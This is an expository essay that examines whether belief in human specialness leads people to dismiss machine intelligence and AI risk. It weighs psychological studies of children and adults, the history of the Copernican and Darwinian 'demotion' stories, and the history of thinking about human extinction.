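# Belief in human specialness and the dismissal of machine intelligence and technological risk

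## What human exceptionalism is, and how it could hide a danger

Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ in kind from other things, are superior to them, or are exempt from what happens to them. Psychologists mostly study it in connection with animals and the environment, but some writers also use it to explain why others do not take artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. In their view, people who like to think of humans as special will not believe that a machine could match humans, and so they dismiss warnings that such machines might do great harm, including causing human extinction. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suspected a motive of this kind as early as 1950.

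The account may be right, but it is a claim about other people's thinking, usually made by those who disagree with them. It also conflates several beliefs that a person can hold separately.

### Three beliefs under one name

Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston asked a group of undergraduates what nature is. Many answered "the outdoors", or named plants and animals that exist without human interference. In Northeastern University's *Human exceptionalism hinders environmental action, Northeastern scientists conclude*, the psychologist John Coley calls this a typical response, in which nature is everything except us. This is the belief that humans and nature differ in kind. A student can hold it without thinking that either is better, and many hikers who hold it prefer nature.

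A belief in human superiority ranks humans above other species. Someone who calls a greedy man a pig is relying on that ranking. The primatologist Christine Webb, whose book *The Arrogant Ape* attacks this belief as a learned one, grants that humans are unique in many ways, since no other species sends rockets into space. But in the Harvard Gazette's *Human exceptionalism is at the root of the ecological crisis*, she rejects treating human strengths as worthier than those of other species.

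Exemption is a belief about what will happen. Someone holds it if they expect a warming climate to wipe out polar bears but assume that people will manage. In 1978, the sociologists William Catton and Riley Dunlap argued that their own discipline was built on a version of this belief. They said that after a quarter century of growth and new technology following the Second World War, sociologists had come to treat modern societies as free of ecological limits. They called this outlook the "Human Exceptionalism Paradigm" and renamed it the "Human Exemptionalism Paradigm" a year later, as Dunlap (2008) recalls in *Promoting a Paradigm Change*.

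A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. In a eulogy for Charles Darwin, who died in 1882, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond praised him for ending the idea that man stood quite apart from other animals. He still considered man superior, though not different in kind. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* reprints his statement that man could now take "his proper place at the head of his brethren".

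People can also see humans as exempt from a danger even when they group humans with other animals in other ways. For *Human Exceptionalist Thinking about Climate Change* (2022), the psychologists Nicole Betz and John Coley gave 54 undergraduates a list of living things, including humans, and asked how likely each was to have certain properties. The students treated humans like other mammals, birds and reptiles when asked about breathing and having a heart, but rated humans much less at risk of extinction from climate change than every other group. Twelve environmental scientists who answered the same climate questions rated humans about as much at risk as birds, fish and plants, though less at risk than other mammals, reptiles and invertebrates. Breathing is an easy test, however, and when asked directly whether human biology is unique, the students gave answers that averaged near the middle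 of the scale, so the study doesn't show that they reject the idea that humans differ in kind from other animals.

The distinction affects what a study finds. Pizza and Kelemen (2023), in *Are Humans Part of the Natural World?*, had 189 young American adults sort pictures into "part of nature" and "not part of nature". About half classed both the human baby and the human adult as part of nature. Where people placed humans did not predict how wrong they thought it was to fell forests or pollute water, but their answers to a separate questionnaire, with items such as "Humans are the most highly evolved species", did. Each extra point on its seven-point scale went with a drop of 0.18 in moral concern on a scale from zero to three, a small effect. People who scored higher were also less likely to count humans as part of nature, with the odds falling by more than half for each extra point. Because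 the questionnaire mixes uniqueness with superiority, it cannot show which of the two lowers moral concern.

### The story of the demotions

Many people learn the idea of wounded human pride from a short list of scientific discoveries. The best-known list is by Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. His essay *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920; first published in German in 1917) described three blows to "mankind's self-love". Copernicus showed that the earth is not at the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that man is "not different from, or better than, the animals", a phrase that combines two of the three beliefs. Psychoanalysis then showed that the conscious self is not master in its own house.

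Freud used the list to explain resistance to his ideas. He opened the essay by saying that the obstacle to accepting psychoanalysis was emotional, and closed it by saying it was no wonder that the ego "obstinately refuses to believe in it". This reasoning allowed him to treat a critic who found his evidence thin as another case of injured vanity. Anyone whose claims about AI meet with disbelief can dismiss critics in the same way.

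Du Bois-Reymond had paired Copernicus with Darwin before Freud did, in the eulogy that the historian Gabriel Finkelstein takes to be Freud's source. In 1993 the historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to the comparison in *The Fourth Discontinuity*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Mazlish held that people differ from machines only in degree and would soon stop thinking of themselves as separate from them. Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but "finally, unconvincing". The comparison is still in use. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard series about what is distinctly human in the "Copernican moment" of AI.

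The first item on the list is poorly supported as history. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, examined how writers before and around Copernicus saw the centre of the universe, and found that most thought of it as the bottom, where coarse, heavy matter sank. Dante put Satan at the exact midpoint, frozen in ice. Galileo presented the new astronomy as a promotion for the earth, which joined "the dance of the stars" and stopped being the place where the filth of the universe collects. As late as 1640, the English Copernican John Wilkins was answering opponents who said that the earth was too vile to belong anywhere except the centre. Danielson dates the rise of the demotion story to the decades after that. The French popularizer Fontenelle, for one, had a character praise Copernicus for humbling human vanity.

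Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, dates the story's familiar modern features to between 1835 and 1925. He allows that the old picture of the cosmos contained a form of anthropocentrism (taking humans as the centre of value or as the standard for judging other minds), but says this did not come from the earth's position. Both historians suspect that people like the story because it flatters them by portraying the ancients as vain and the moderns as brave enough to face the facts. That too is a guess about motive, and Danielson says he cannot prove it, writing that it is "much easier to expose factual error than to account for motivation".

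Darwin's theory did meet fierce opposition, so the second item on Freud's list has better support. But people could have opposed the theory for reasons other than pride. Du Bois-Reymond himself conceded in 1882 that many links between humans and apes were still missing, and a reader of the time could have been waiting for better fossils. Freud drew up his list centuries after Copernicus and decades after Darwin, so it cannot show why a given person resisted either of them. It is even weaker evidence about people who doubt claims about AI.

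### From belief to dismissal

The claim about AI has three steps: people believe that humans are special, this belief leads them to underrate what machines can do or will soon be able to do, and they therefore underrate the danger.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggests that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms humans, could threaten people's sense of self-worth. For at least some people, he writes, this "could be a significant reason to reject information" about it, even when the information is true. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, quotes this passage in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and lists the threat to self-worth as one of several causes of such skepticism. Yampolskiy thinks the danger from AI is grave and likens those who deny it to climate change deniers.

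The chain can fail at its first step, because not everyone holds the belief. The adults in Pizza and Kelemen's study averaged 3.93 on the seven-point questionnaire, about the midpoint. They were young, mostly college-educated and somewhat liberal, so other groups may well score differently.

Belief in human specialness also need not lead to a low opinion of machines. A person can be certain that only humans have souls, or that only humans are conscious, and still expect a machine to outdo every human at chess or at planning a war. The belief might even make people more worried about machines. Psychologists speak of identity threat when people feel that something endangers what makes their group distinct, and of realistic threat when they feel that it endangers their safety, jobs or resources. Boles writes of "profound discomfort" at the thought that AI may take over part of what humans now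 decide and create. Someone who feels that discomfort might avoid the subject, which fits the idea that exceptionalism hides a danger, but they might instead want the machines stopped.

People can have a low opinion of machines and still worry about them. Yampolskiy points out that software well below human general intelligence can already do damage in crime, armed conflict, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a machine does not need a humanlike mind to be dangerous. Some people dismiss the risk even though they think highly of machines. The objections to AI risk that Yampolskiy collects include the views that a superintelligence would be benevolent and that the smarter beings ought to win. People who hold the second view dismiss the danger because they do not think humans deserve special treatment.

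Belief in human specialness can also lead people to dismiss the risk more directly, without underrating machines. A person who thinks that humans are exempt from extinction can grant machines every capability and still assume that humanity will survive.

### Other reasons to dismiss a danger

Even where people who believe in human specialness do dismiss the danger, something else may be the cause. Four rivals come up again and again:

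- Researchers and companies have promised thinking machines before and failed to deliver on time, so listeners discount the next promise.
- Some people have looked at the evidence for a particular danger and honestly find it weak.
- Some have money, a career or a political programme that depends on AI going ahead, and a warning threatens it.
- Nobody has lived through a catastrophe of this kind, and people find it hard to imagine what has never happened.

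Yampolskiy writes far more about conflict of interest than about wounded self-worth, and compares AI developers to tobacco and oil companies. Likewise, only a handful of the roughly 35 objections he lists deny machines an ability that people might want to keep for themselves, such as consciousness or making novel plans. Most are about timing, priorities, methods of control or the motives of the people giving the warning. Someone could raise one of those objections out of wounded self-worth, but showing this would take separate evidence.

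Climate research has had a similar dispute. *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, an article in a psychology journal, objects to blaming inaction on "psychological barriers" in human nature, partly because such explanations play down how much people and populations differ. The same objection applies here, because if belief in human specialness were universal, it could not explain why one engineer is worried about AI and a colleague is not.

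### What would count as evidence

To separate the belief's effect from rival explanations, researchers need to compare people who differ in the belief but are otherwise alike, or change the belief and see what follows. Four terms describe these methods.

Betz and Coley found that students who thought in more exceptionalist ways had weaker eco-friendly attitudes and habits. This correlation alone doesn't establish the cause. The belief might produce the attitudes, or people who care little about the environment might find it comfortable to think humans are safe. A third factor, such as upbringing or politics, might also produce both.

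In an experiment, the researcher changes one thing and assigns people at random to each version, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Pizza and Kelemen did this with six- and seven-year-olds, each of whom saw one of three short films that presented the Earth as an object, an animal or a person. Any reliable difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the film. Betz and Coley used concept maps, diagrams that link ideas, to highlight the connections between humans and climate change, and exceptionalist thinking decreased. This is evidence that the belief can shift, but the link between the belief and people's habits still rests on correlation.

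A mediator is a step through which a cause is thought to act. Kim and Coley (2024), in *Conceptualizations of the human-nature relationship as a predictor of pro-environmental attitudes*, found that people who believed more strongly in human superiority had weaker intentions to protect the environment. Part of that link ran through a mediator, how far people valued nature for its own sake. In the chain about AI, the proposed mediator is a low opinion of machines. A study that measures everything at one sitting can show that the data fit such a path, but other paths may fit equally well.

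A moderator is a trait that makes an effect stronger or weaker. Among the children in Pizza and Kelemen's study, those who counted humans as part of nature showed more concern for the environment only if they also tended to reason about how living things depend on one another. A link like that can look weak or disappear when averaged over all the children. Belief in human specialness could also be a moderator. News of a machine's success might alarm a person who holds the belief firmly but not a person who doesn't hold it.

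## Whether belief in human specialness is innate or learned

It matters whether people are born believing that humans are special or learn to believe it, because a belief that everyone held equally could not explain why people disagree about AI. Most of the evidence comes from children, because an innate belief ought to appear early and in every culture. However, age is an imperfect guide, since children learn most of a language by the age of four, and adult teeth come in late even though they are innate.

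### How children reason about living things

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey reported the best-known evidence for an early human-centred view in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). She taught children and adults in Boston that either people, dogs or bees have an unfamiliar body part, such as an omentum (a fold of tissue in the abdomen). Days later, she asked which other things had one. Four-year-olds who had learned the fact about people extended it to other animals, more readily the more an animal resembled a human. Those who had learned it about dogs or bees extended it to few other animals. The four-year-olds also reasoned more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people. Older children and adults reasoned freely from one animal to another, whether or not they started from a human.

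Carey concluded that all young children are anthropocentric, in that they understand living things by comparing them with people. On her account, as children grow up they replace this view with one in which humans are one species among many.

City children may know more about people than about dogs or bees. In Tokyo, Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano found that children who had helped to raise goldfish drew conclusions about other animals from goldfish as well as from humans. Other researchers gave children in rural communities a quicker version of Carey's task and found no preference for reasoning from humans. City children who did the quicker version showed no preference either, so researchers could not tell whether the community or the procedure had made the difference.

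In *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning* (2010), Medin, Waxman and colleagues therefore went back to a procedure close to Carey's. They interviewed 381 children aged four to ten in Chicago, in the small Wisconsin town of Shawano, and on the neighbouring reservation of the Menominee, a Native American people in whose origin story humans came from the bear. On the first day, each child learned either that people have an omentum or that dogs do, and drew it as a small circle on a picture. A day or two later, the child looked at 16 photographs, including a bear, a maple and a pencil, and said which had one.

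Among the four- and five-year-olds, only the Chicago children showed both signs that Carey had described. The European American children in Shawano extended the fact to more animals when they learned it about a dog than about a person, though they still extended it more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people. Menominee children extended it to more animals when they learned it about a person than about a dog, but they extended it no more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people. By age nine or ten, children in all three places extended the fact to more animals when they learned it about a dog.

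These results count against a universal starting point, but they don't show that the Chicago children thought more highly of humans. When the new fact was about people, young children in Chicago and Shawano extended it about equally far. The Chicago children extended it less far only when it was about dogs, as one would expect of children who know less about dogs. Yet owning a pet made no reliable difference. Medin and colleagues think that city children also absorb a human-centred view from the way people around them talk.

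Rural children might still begin with a human-centred view and outgrow it sooner. To check, Patricia Herrmann, Waxman and Medin tested 64 city children aged three or five, using the made-up property of having "andro inside". In Boise State Public Radio's *Humans Are Animals, Too* (2016), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports that the five-year-olds reasoned more readily from humans to other animals than the reverse, as Carey's had, but the three-year-olds reasoned equally well in both directions. She also describes a study of 44 children and adults from an indigenous community in Argentina's Chaco forest. Neither the children nor the adults favoured humans as a starting point, although they did distinguish humans from other animals.

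Storybooks may be one source of the city children's habit. In *Humans (really) are animals* (2014), Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues taught 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area that either people or dogs have andro inside. An experimenter then read to each child for three minutes. Some heard about the Berenstain Bears, who wear clothes and hold birthday parties, and others heard about real bears from an animal encyclopedia. Only the storybook group extended what they had learned about people to other animals more than what they had learned about dogs. Of the children who had learned that dogs have andro, 94% in the encyclopedia group thought a bear would have it too, against 69% in the storybook group. There were only about 15 children in each combination of book and animal. Every child heard one of the books, so the experiment can't show how they would have answered without one.

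All of these tasks concern what is inside bodies. A child who expects dogs to have whatever people have is using humans as the standard example of an animal. This is anthropocentric, but it hardly sets humans apart from other animals. Reluctance to reason from dogs to people is closer to believing that humans differ in kind. In a related study that Medin and colleagues discuss, children who first learned a fact about an animal typically did not extend it to people, and often said that humans are not animals.

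### Whether humans count as part of nature

Children in the Boston area seem to separate humans from nature early. Pizza and Kelemen asked 68 six- and seven-year-olds what the word "nature" covers, and only 10% mentioned people, about the same as among adults (12%). In a picture-sorting task given to both groups, 34% of the children counted humans as part of nature, compared with about half of the adults.

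If children simply learned to set humans apart as they grew up, the adults should have left humans out of nature more often than the children did. But the two groups are hard to compare, because the adults came from all over the United States and answered online, while an experimenter led the children through a shorter version of the task. The answers also depend on what people take "nature" to mean. More than a quarter of the adults said that nature is whatever is untouched or not man-made, and someone can use the word that way while knowing that humans evolved.

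Children were also more likely to count humans as part of nature if the short film they had just seen portrayed the Earth as a person or an animal rather than as an object. The size of this effect is very uncertain because each group had so few children.

Culture probably matters too. *Wild animals connect us with nature*, a review of research on children and wildlife, describes interviews with Menominee and European American children aged five to seven, in which the Menominee children more often mentioned how living things depend on one another and tended to imitate wild animals as they talked.

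### Whose life to save

A child can think of humans as separate from nature without thinking that humans matter more than other animals. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults thought humans matter more. The researchers described two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, and asked participants which they would save, with "can't decide" as an option. The numbers on board varied from one to 100.

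| Dilemma and choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog: save the person | 35% | 85% |
| One person or one dog: save the dog | 28% | 8% |
| One person or one pig: save the person | 57% | 93% |
| One person or one pig: save the pig | 18% | 3% |

When choosing between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. The adults were therefore less united than Wilks and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that "almost all" adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs.

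The pattern held when the researchers excluded children who had, for instance, saved ten plates over a person, so the children were not simply picking the bigger number. Nor did they credit dogs and pigs with more intelligence than adults did. In a second study, the researchers asked 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do. The children again favoured humans much less than the adults did, but this time leaned slightly towards people over dogs.

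Adults may value humans for their intelligence or just for being human, and some philosophers call the second attitude speciesism. To separate the two, Caviola and Wilks (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, told children aged six to ten and adults in the United States and Spain a story about a magical snowfall. It had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, but all of them could feel pain equally. The participants then chose whom to save. Choosing the person scored −1, choosing the monkey scored 1 and indecision scored 0. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, and the Spanish figures were nearly the same. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards saving the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards saving the person.

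Wilks and colleagues suggest that adolescents learn to put humans first as they find out how people use animals for food and experiments. Their results are consistent with this, because the children's answers did not change reliably between the ages of five and nine. But they tested no adolescents, and a preference that grows in the teenage years could come partly from maturation as well as teaching. Children who spent time with dogs favoured dogs over people, while children who spent no time with dogs favoured people, so experience may play a part. Families that keep dogs may also tell their children different things about animals than other families do.

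Children in Chicago stop using humans as the standard for understanding other animals' bodies by about age ten, but American adults put human lives ahead of animals' lives far more firmly than ten-year-olds do. If both tendencies came from a single innate belief in human specialness, we would not expect one to weaken with age while the other strengthened.

### Fear of death as a motive

Some psychologists think belief in human specialness meets an emotional need, in which case it might persist whatever adults taught their children. According to terror management theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that give their lives lasting meaning. Animals remind people of death because they die and decay, and a person who is only an animal will do the same.

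Jamie Goldenberg and colleagues tested this idea in *I Am Not an Animal* (2001). They asked some participants to write about their own death and others about another unpleasant experience. Those who had written about death then gave higher ratings to an essay that described humans as distinct from animals. In another experiment, thinking about death made people report more disgust at animals and bodily products.

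Javier Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated the essay experiment with 128 volunteers in *Are We Truly Special and Unique?* (2019) and found no evidence that thinking about death made a difference. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce another of the theory's classic findings, that reminders of death make Americans more defensive of their country. They failed, with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Armand Chatard and other defenders of the theory objected that the team had not followed its own plan for sample sizes, and reported finding the effect when they applied that plan.

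An earlier review by Brian Burke and colleagues in 2010 pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate average effect. Such averages tend to be too high because journals have been more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Fear of death may still lead some people to insist that they are not animals, but the experiments give little reason to be confident that it does. Even a solid effect would not show whether the belief is innate or learned, because a frightened person could cling to an idea they learned from their culture.

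### The case in *The Arrogant Ape*

Christine Webb argues in *The Arrogant Ape* (2025) that the belief is entirely cultural. In an essay for Nautilus, she cites the experiments on children and the many Indigenous traditions that regard animals, rivers and forests as kin. She blames dominant Western traditions for the belief, and colonialism and capitalism for spreading it. According to the Harvard Gazette, she finds it even in the scientific word "primates", which Carl Linnaeus chose in the 18th century to give humans, apes and monkeys the first rank. In a favourable review also titled *The Arrogant Ape*, Tague (2025) highlights her point that in everyday language cows become beef and calves become veal.

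Webb's claim about other cultures goes further than the evidence. The sinking-boat dilemmas come from Western countries, and Caviola and Wilks describe the view that humans matter more than all other animals as a defining feature of most moral systems, past and present. They point out that ancient herding peoples lived close to their animals and still used them for food, labour and ritual. Some of this disagreement may come from conflating different beliefs. A herder can regard a goat as kin and still eat it, so the idea that humans differ in kind from other animals may vary between cultures much more than the habit of putting humans first.

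Webb also argues that scientists have supported the belief with unfair tests, comparing chimpanzees raised in captivity with free humans and concluding that humans are cleverer or kinder. *We're Not So Special*, a review of her book by the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein, describes her examples. Captive chimpanzees do not appear to share food or cooperate in laboratory tests, but wild ones share meat, honey and tools. Dogs fail to recognize themselves in a mirror but can tell their own smell from other dogs', which Webb counts as a form of self-awareness suited to an animal that relies on its nose.

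These are good reasons to distrust particular comparisons, but they are weaker evidence about motive, since one reason researchers use captive chimpanzees is that they are easier to study than wild ones. Fairer tests might close only some of the gaps between humans and apes. Whether humans are superior is also a separate question from how people come to think so, since people learn true beliefs as well as false ones.

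Sunstein calls the book "remarkable". But Webb claims that human exceptionalism is driving forest fires, extinctions and pandemics, and Sunstein writes that this "may or may not be right" because "the causal chains are not simple here".

### If the belief is learned

Research on children's reasoning suggests that at least some forms of belief in human specialness vary between cultures, as learned beliefs can. Researchers could therefore test the claim about AI by checking whether people dismiss machine intelligence more often in cultures where the belief is stronger, though differences in wealth, politics and experience with technology could also explain such a pattern.

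A learned belief can also change, though not always easily. The storybook and the films changed children's answers within minutes, but the researchers measured those answers in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Waxman and colleagues think the five-year-olds already had both a human-centred view of humans and a biological one, and that the encyclopedia brought out the biological view rather than teaching them a new one.

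Adults also switch between seeing humans as animals and seeing them as separate. Lombrozo notes that newspaper headlines sometimes use "animals" to include humans and sometimes to exclude them, without confusing anyone. She also cautions that people may think differently about human minds than about human bodies. Someone who agrees that humans are animals when discussing disease may resist the idea when discussing thought, which is the subject that matters for AI.

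## The belief that humans cannot die out

Someone who assumes that humanity will always survive has no reason to worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that almost everyone once assumed this. He argues that people had to discover the idea of human extinction and could hardly conceive of it before about the 18th century. Psychologists have found a milder form of the assumption among American students today.

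### Why nothing could be lost for good

People have told stories about the end of the world for thousands of years. In those stories, gods, souls or a reborn world usually remain, and the ending serves a moral purpose. Moynihan (2020) writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the ancient mythologies contain nothing like the modern idea that humans might disappear for no reason and that the universe would carry on without them.

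Moynihan thinks the main obstacle was the belief that whatever can happen does happen, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude in 1936. Moynihan describes several versions of it in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. The mildest is that everything possible will happen at some time. A stronger one adds that it will keep happening, and the strongest is that it is all happening already.

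The principle makes more sense given an older notion of possibility. According to Moynihan, ancient thinkers counted something as possible only if it sometimes happens, whereas philosophers today usually require only that it involve no contradiction. Aristotle also believed that the world had no beginning, so any species that could vanish for good would have had endless time to do so. Yet the world is full of species, and on Moynihan's reading, Aristotle concluded that they are imperishable. By the same reasoning, humans are among the things that sometimes happen, because they exist now, and they will exist again even if a catastrophe kills them all.

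The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, but he also held that nature replaces whatever it loses, so there can be "no final instance of a dying kind". Plato described cataclysms that had wiped out earlier peoples as part of an endless cycle. Aristotle took the idea of repetition so far that he doubted whether we can safely say we live after the Trojan War, because another would follow.

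Lovejoy read Aristotle as rejecting plenitude, because Aristotle wrote in his *Metaphysics* that not everything possible has to exist. Moynihan, however, relies on later historians of logic, who he says broadly agree that plenitude was the main way of thinking about possibility until the late Middle Ages.

If Moynihan is right, the ancient belief had little to do with human specialness, because plenitude implied that no species, human or otherwise, could be lost for good. He points out that many pagan writers discussed humanity's place in the world with indifference and still expected humanity to return. They did not think humans were exempt from what happens to other species.

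Christian thinkers tied plenitude to value, arguing that God had made the world as full of good things as it could be. An essay in Salon (2023) gives Christianity a larger role than Moynihan does. Christians believed that every human being is immortal, and therefore that humanity is too, and that God's plan for the universe required people. This explanation does depend on human specialness, since Christians traditionally didn't consider animals immortal or essential to God's plan. Moynihan replies in effect that Lucretius was a materialist and still failed to grasp human extinction. That shows that people could rule out extinction without Christianity, but not that plenitude mattered most to medieval Christians.

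Theologians also helped to overturn the principle of plenitude. Some disliked Aristotle's picture because it seemed to leave God no freedom to make the world differently. Starting with the Persian theologian al-Ghazali around 1100, they developed the newer idea that something is possible if it involves no contradiction. Two centuries later, William of Ockham and others could imagine a world with no human minds in it, although they were sure that God would never create one.

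### Fossils and Cuvier's elephants

In the late 17th century, a few scientists accepted that species could die out but did not think humanity could. Robert Hooke proposed that huge earthquakes had destroyed some species, and Edmond Halley suggested that a comet could have killed everything on earth. Moynihan reports that both men assumed people had reappeared after such disasters. Hooke imagined an earlier civilization that had known more than his own.

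Most eighteenth-century naturalists did not accept that any animal species could die out. Barrow (2009), in *Nature's Ghosts*, describes how the future American president Thomas Jefferson listed the mammoth among America's living animals in the 1780s, although he had only seen its bones. Jefferson wrote that nature had never "permitted any one race of her animals to become extinct". Many educated people thought of all creatures as links in a chain leading up to God, so the loss of one would break the chain. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus believed that Providence kept every species in balance, ultimately for the sake of humans. This belief was a form of anthropocentrism, but the balance protected every other species too, and Linnaeus refused to believe that even a fossil shellfish had died out completely.

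Jefferson also had a patriotic motive. The leading French naturalist, the Comte de Buffon, had claimed that America's climate made its animals puny, and a living animal six times the size of an elephant would have been a good counterexample. Jefferson did consider the evidence. Native Americans had told of such animals in the north and west, which no naturalist had explored, and he later asked the explorers Lewis and Clark to look out for them.

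It was reasonable to suspend judgment about sea creatures too. The English naturalist John Ray knew of stalked crinoids, relatives of the starfish, only as fossils. He thought it too early to call them extinct, and naturalists found living ones in the West Indies about fifty years after his death in 1705.

Large land animals are harder to overlook. In April 1796, the young French anatomist Georges Cuvier read a paper on elephants to the National Institute in Paris (translated in Rudwick's *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*). Cuvier had two elephant skulls, one from Ceylon and one from the Cape of Good Hope, from a collection France had taken from the defeated Dutch. He showed that the two elephants differed more than a horse does from a donkey, so they belonged to separate species. He then compared the teeth and jaws of Siberian mammoths with those of elephants and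 found that mammoths were a third species.

Until then, scholars had explained the Siberian bones as the remains of ordinary elephants that a flood had swept north, or that had lived there when the region was warm. If the bones came from a different animal, scholars had to explain what had happened to it. Cuvier concluded that a catastrophe had destroyed an earlier world that was "not subject to man's dominion". In the fuller version of 1799, he added that today's creatures "will perhaps one day find themselves likewise destroyed and replaced by others".

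By 1800 Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. According to Barrow, most naturalists in Europe and America had accepted extinction by the time Jefferson died in 1826, and Jefferson had privately admitted that some species might be lost. Naturalists had resisted the idea for more than a century but accepted it within about thirty years of seeing good evidence. This suggests that many of them had been waiting for such evidence, whatever they felt about their own place in nature.

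### Accepting extinction for humans

People could accept that mammoths had died out without believing that humans could die out too. In the 1830s the British geologist Charles Lyell still expected lost animals to return when the right conditions returned, and wrote that the iguanodon, a dinosaur, might reappear in the woods. A few years later the theologian Edward Nares concluded, "Here then is no extinction for us". Moynihan reports that by the late 1850s Lyell had admitted in his private notebooks that humans must be subject to the same law of extinction as animals. He remained confident that more intelligent beings would take our place.

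This confidence survived after people gave up the idea of plenitude. Many early supporters of Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859, took evolution to mean progress, which strengthened their faith that humans would adapt to anything. According to Moynihan's timeline, many thinkers still believed in 1918 that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again if humanity disappeared. This view is closer to human exceptionalism than the ancient one was, because it treats minds like ours as the outcome evolution tends toward.

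But belief in human superiority could also make people more afraid of extinction. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021), a critical review of *X-Risk*, describes an influential group of Darwin's contemporaries and successors who accepted that humans are animals and could die out, but still considered them uniquely privileged. They reasoned that only humans could foresee their own extinction and perhaps prevent it. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1934 that other organisms merely undergo evolution, whereas man could become its "conscious trustee". Two years later he warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics, controlling who has children to "improve" the population.

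Harper's main complaint is that *X-Risk* never mentions eugenics by name, although many of the people who worried most about human extinction supported it. Several of those he quotes worried at least as much about the poor having more children than the rich as about extinction. Their views are weak evidence of how most people thought, but they show that someone can rank humans above every other species and still take a threat to humanity very seriously.

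Moynihan's claim that human extinction was once unthinkable is hard to test because few people's thoughts survive in writing, a problem he compares to gaps in the fossil record. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be proved wrong by a text from about 300 BC with as detailed a view of humanity's future as that of Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020). He admitted that this is a very high bar. A passing remark by an ancient writer that humans might disappear for good would not meet it, though it would show that someone had thought of extinction.

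Moynihan also agrees that people in earlier centuries saw little material change in their lifetimes, and that nobody had watched a species die out. They would have had little reason to expect human extinction even if they had no theory of what was possible. The difficulty of imagining what has never happened could explain much of the past silence about extinction, without any appeal to plenitude or human pride.

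### How students rate the danger to humans

Some people still assume that humans will be spared. Kim and Coley (2025), in *Mental Models Matter*, cite research in which city children, their guardians and medical students firmly believed that humans have some inherent protection from extinction. Betz and Coley measured a similar belief about climate change in *Human Exceptionalist Thinking about Climate Change*. Students and environmental scientists rated humans and 12 other organisms, including wolves, hummingbirds, coral and algae, on a scale from one (extremely unlikely) to seven (extremely likely). Two of the questions were about causing climate change and two were about suffering from it.

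| Question | Students' ratings of humans | Scientists' ratings of humans | Variation that goes with kind of organism (students, scientists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to climate change | Far above every other group | Far above every other group | 38%, 65% |
| Emits greenhouse gases | Above every other group | No reliable difference | 23%, 8% |
| Will lose habitat | Below every other group | Above birds and plants, and below no group | 12%, 50% |
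| Will face extinction | Below every other group | Below other mammals, reptiles and invertebrates, and level with birds, fish and plants | 17%, 42% |

The percentages are effect sizes, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that depended on which kind of organism people were rating. A high figure therefore does not necessarily mean that people set humans apart. On extinction, the scientists' figure is more than twice the students' because the scientists also distinguished between other kinds of organism, while the students mostly divided organisms into humans and everything else.

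The students also agreed more than the scientists with statements such as "humans will be impacted by climate change very differently than other species". On the climate statements, the students' average was 0.39 standard deviations above the midpoint of the scale, while the scientists' was at least 0.75 below it. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. But the two groups agreed equally with a statement that humans have unique attributes that will influence how climate change affects them.

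Humans do have such attributes. They live on every continent, and they can build sea defences and plant different crops, while coral cannot move away from warm water. It is reasonable to expect humans to outlast coral, and the scientists, like the students, rated invertebrates as more at risk than humans. The students also rated humans as safer than birds, fish and plants, which the scientists did not. But Betz and Coley had ratings from only 12 scientists, so they could easily have missed a real difference in how the scientists rated these groups.

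The students look more clearly mistaken about habitat, but it is not obvious what losing habitat means for a species that lives almost everywhere. A family that abandons a flooded coast has lost its home, though people in general still have plenty of places to live. A student who was thinking of people in general would have given a low rating.

Even if a student is right to trust human ingenuity to protect people from rising seas, that is no reason to feel safe from a danger that human ingenuity creates. Betz and Coley asked only about climate change, so their results can't show whether people are equally confident about new technology.

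They suggest other reasons people might expect humans to be spared. People tend to be optimistic, many like to believe the innocent do not suffer, and some may find the subject too distressing to think about. None of these requires a belief that humans are special.

The belief that humans are different can also lead people to the right answer. Students and scientists agreed that humans contribute to climate change far more than any other organism. The students may also have been right about greenhouse gases. All the organisms on the list give off carbon dioxide, so the scientists may have taken the question to be whether a species emits any, while the students took it to be which species emit too much.

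### Whether the belief changes what people do

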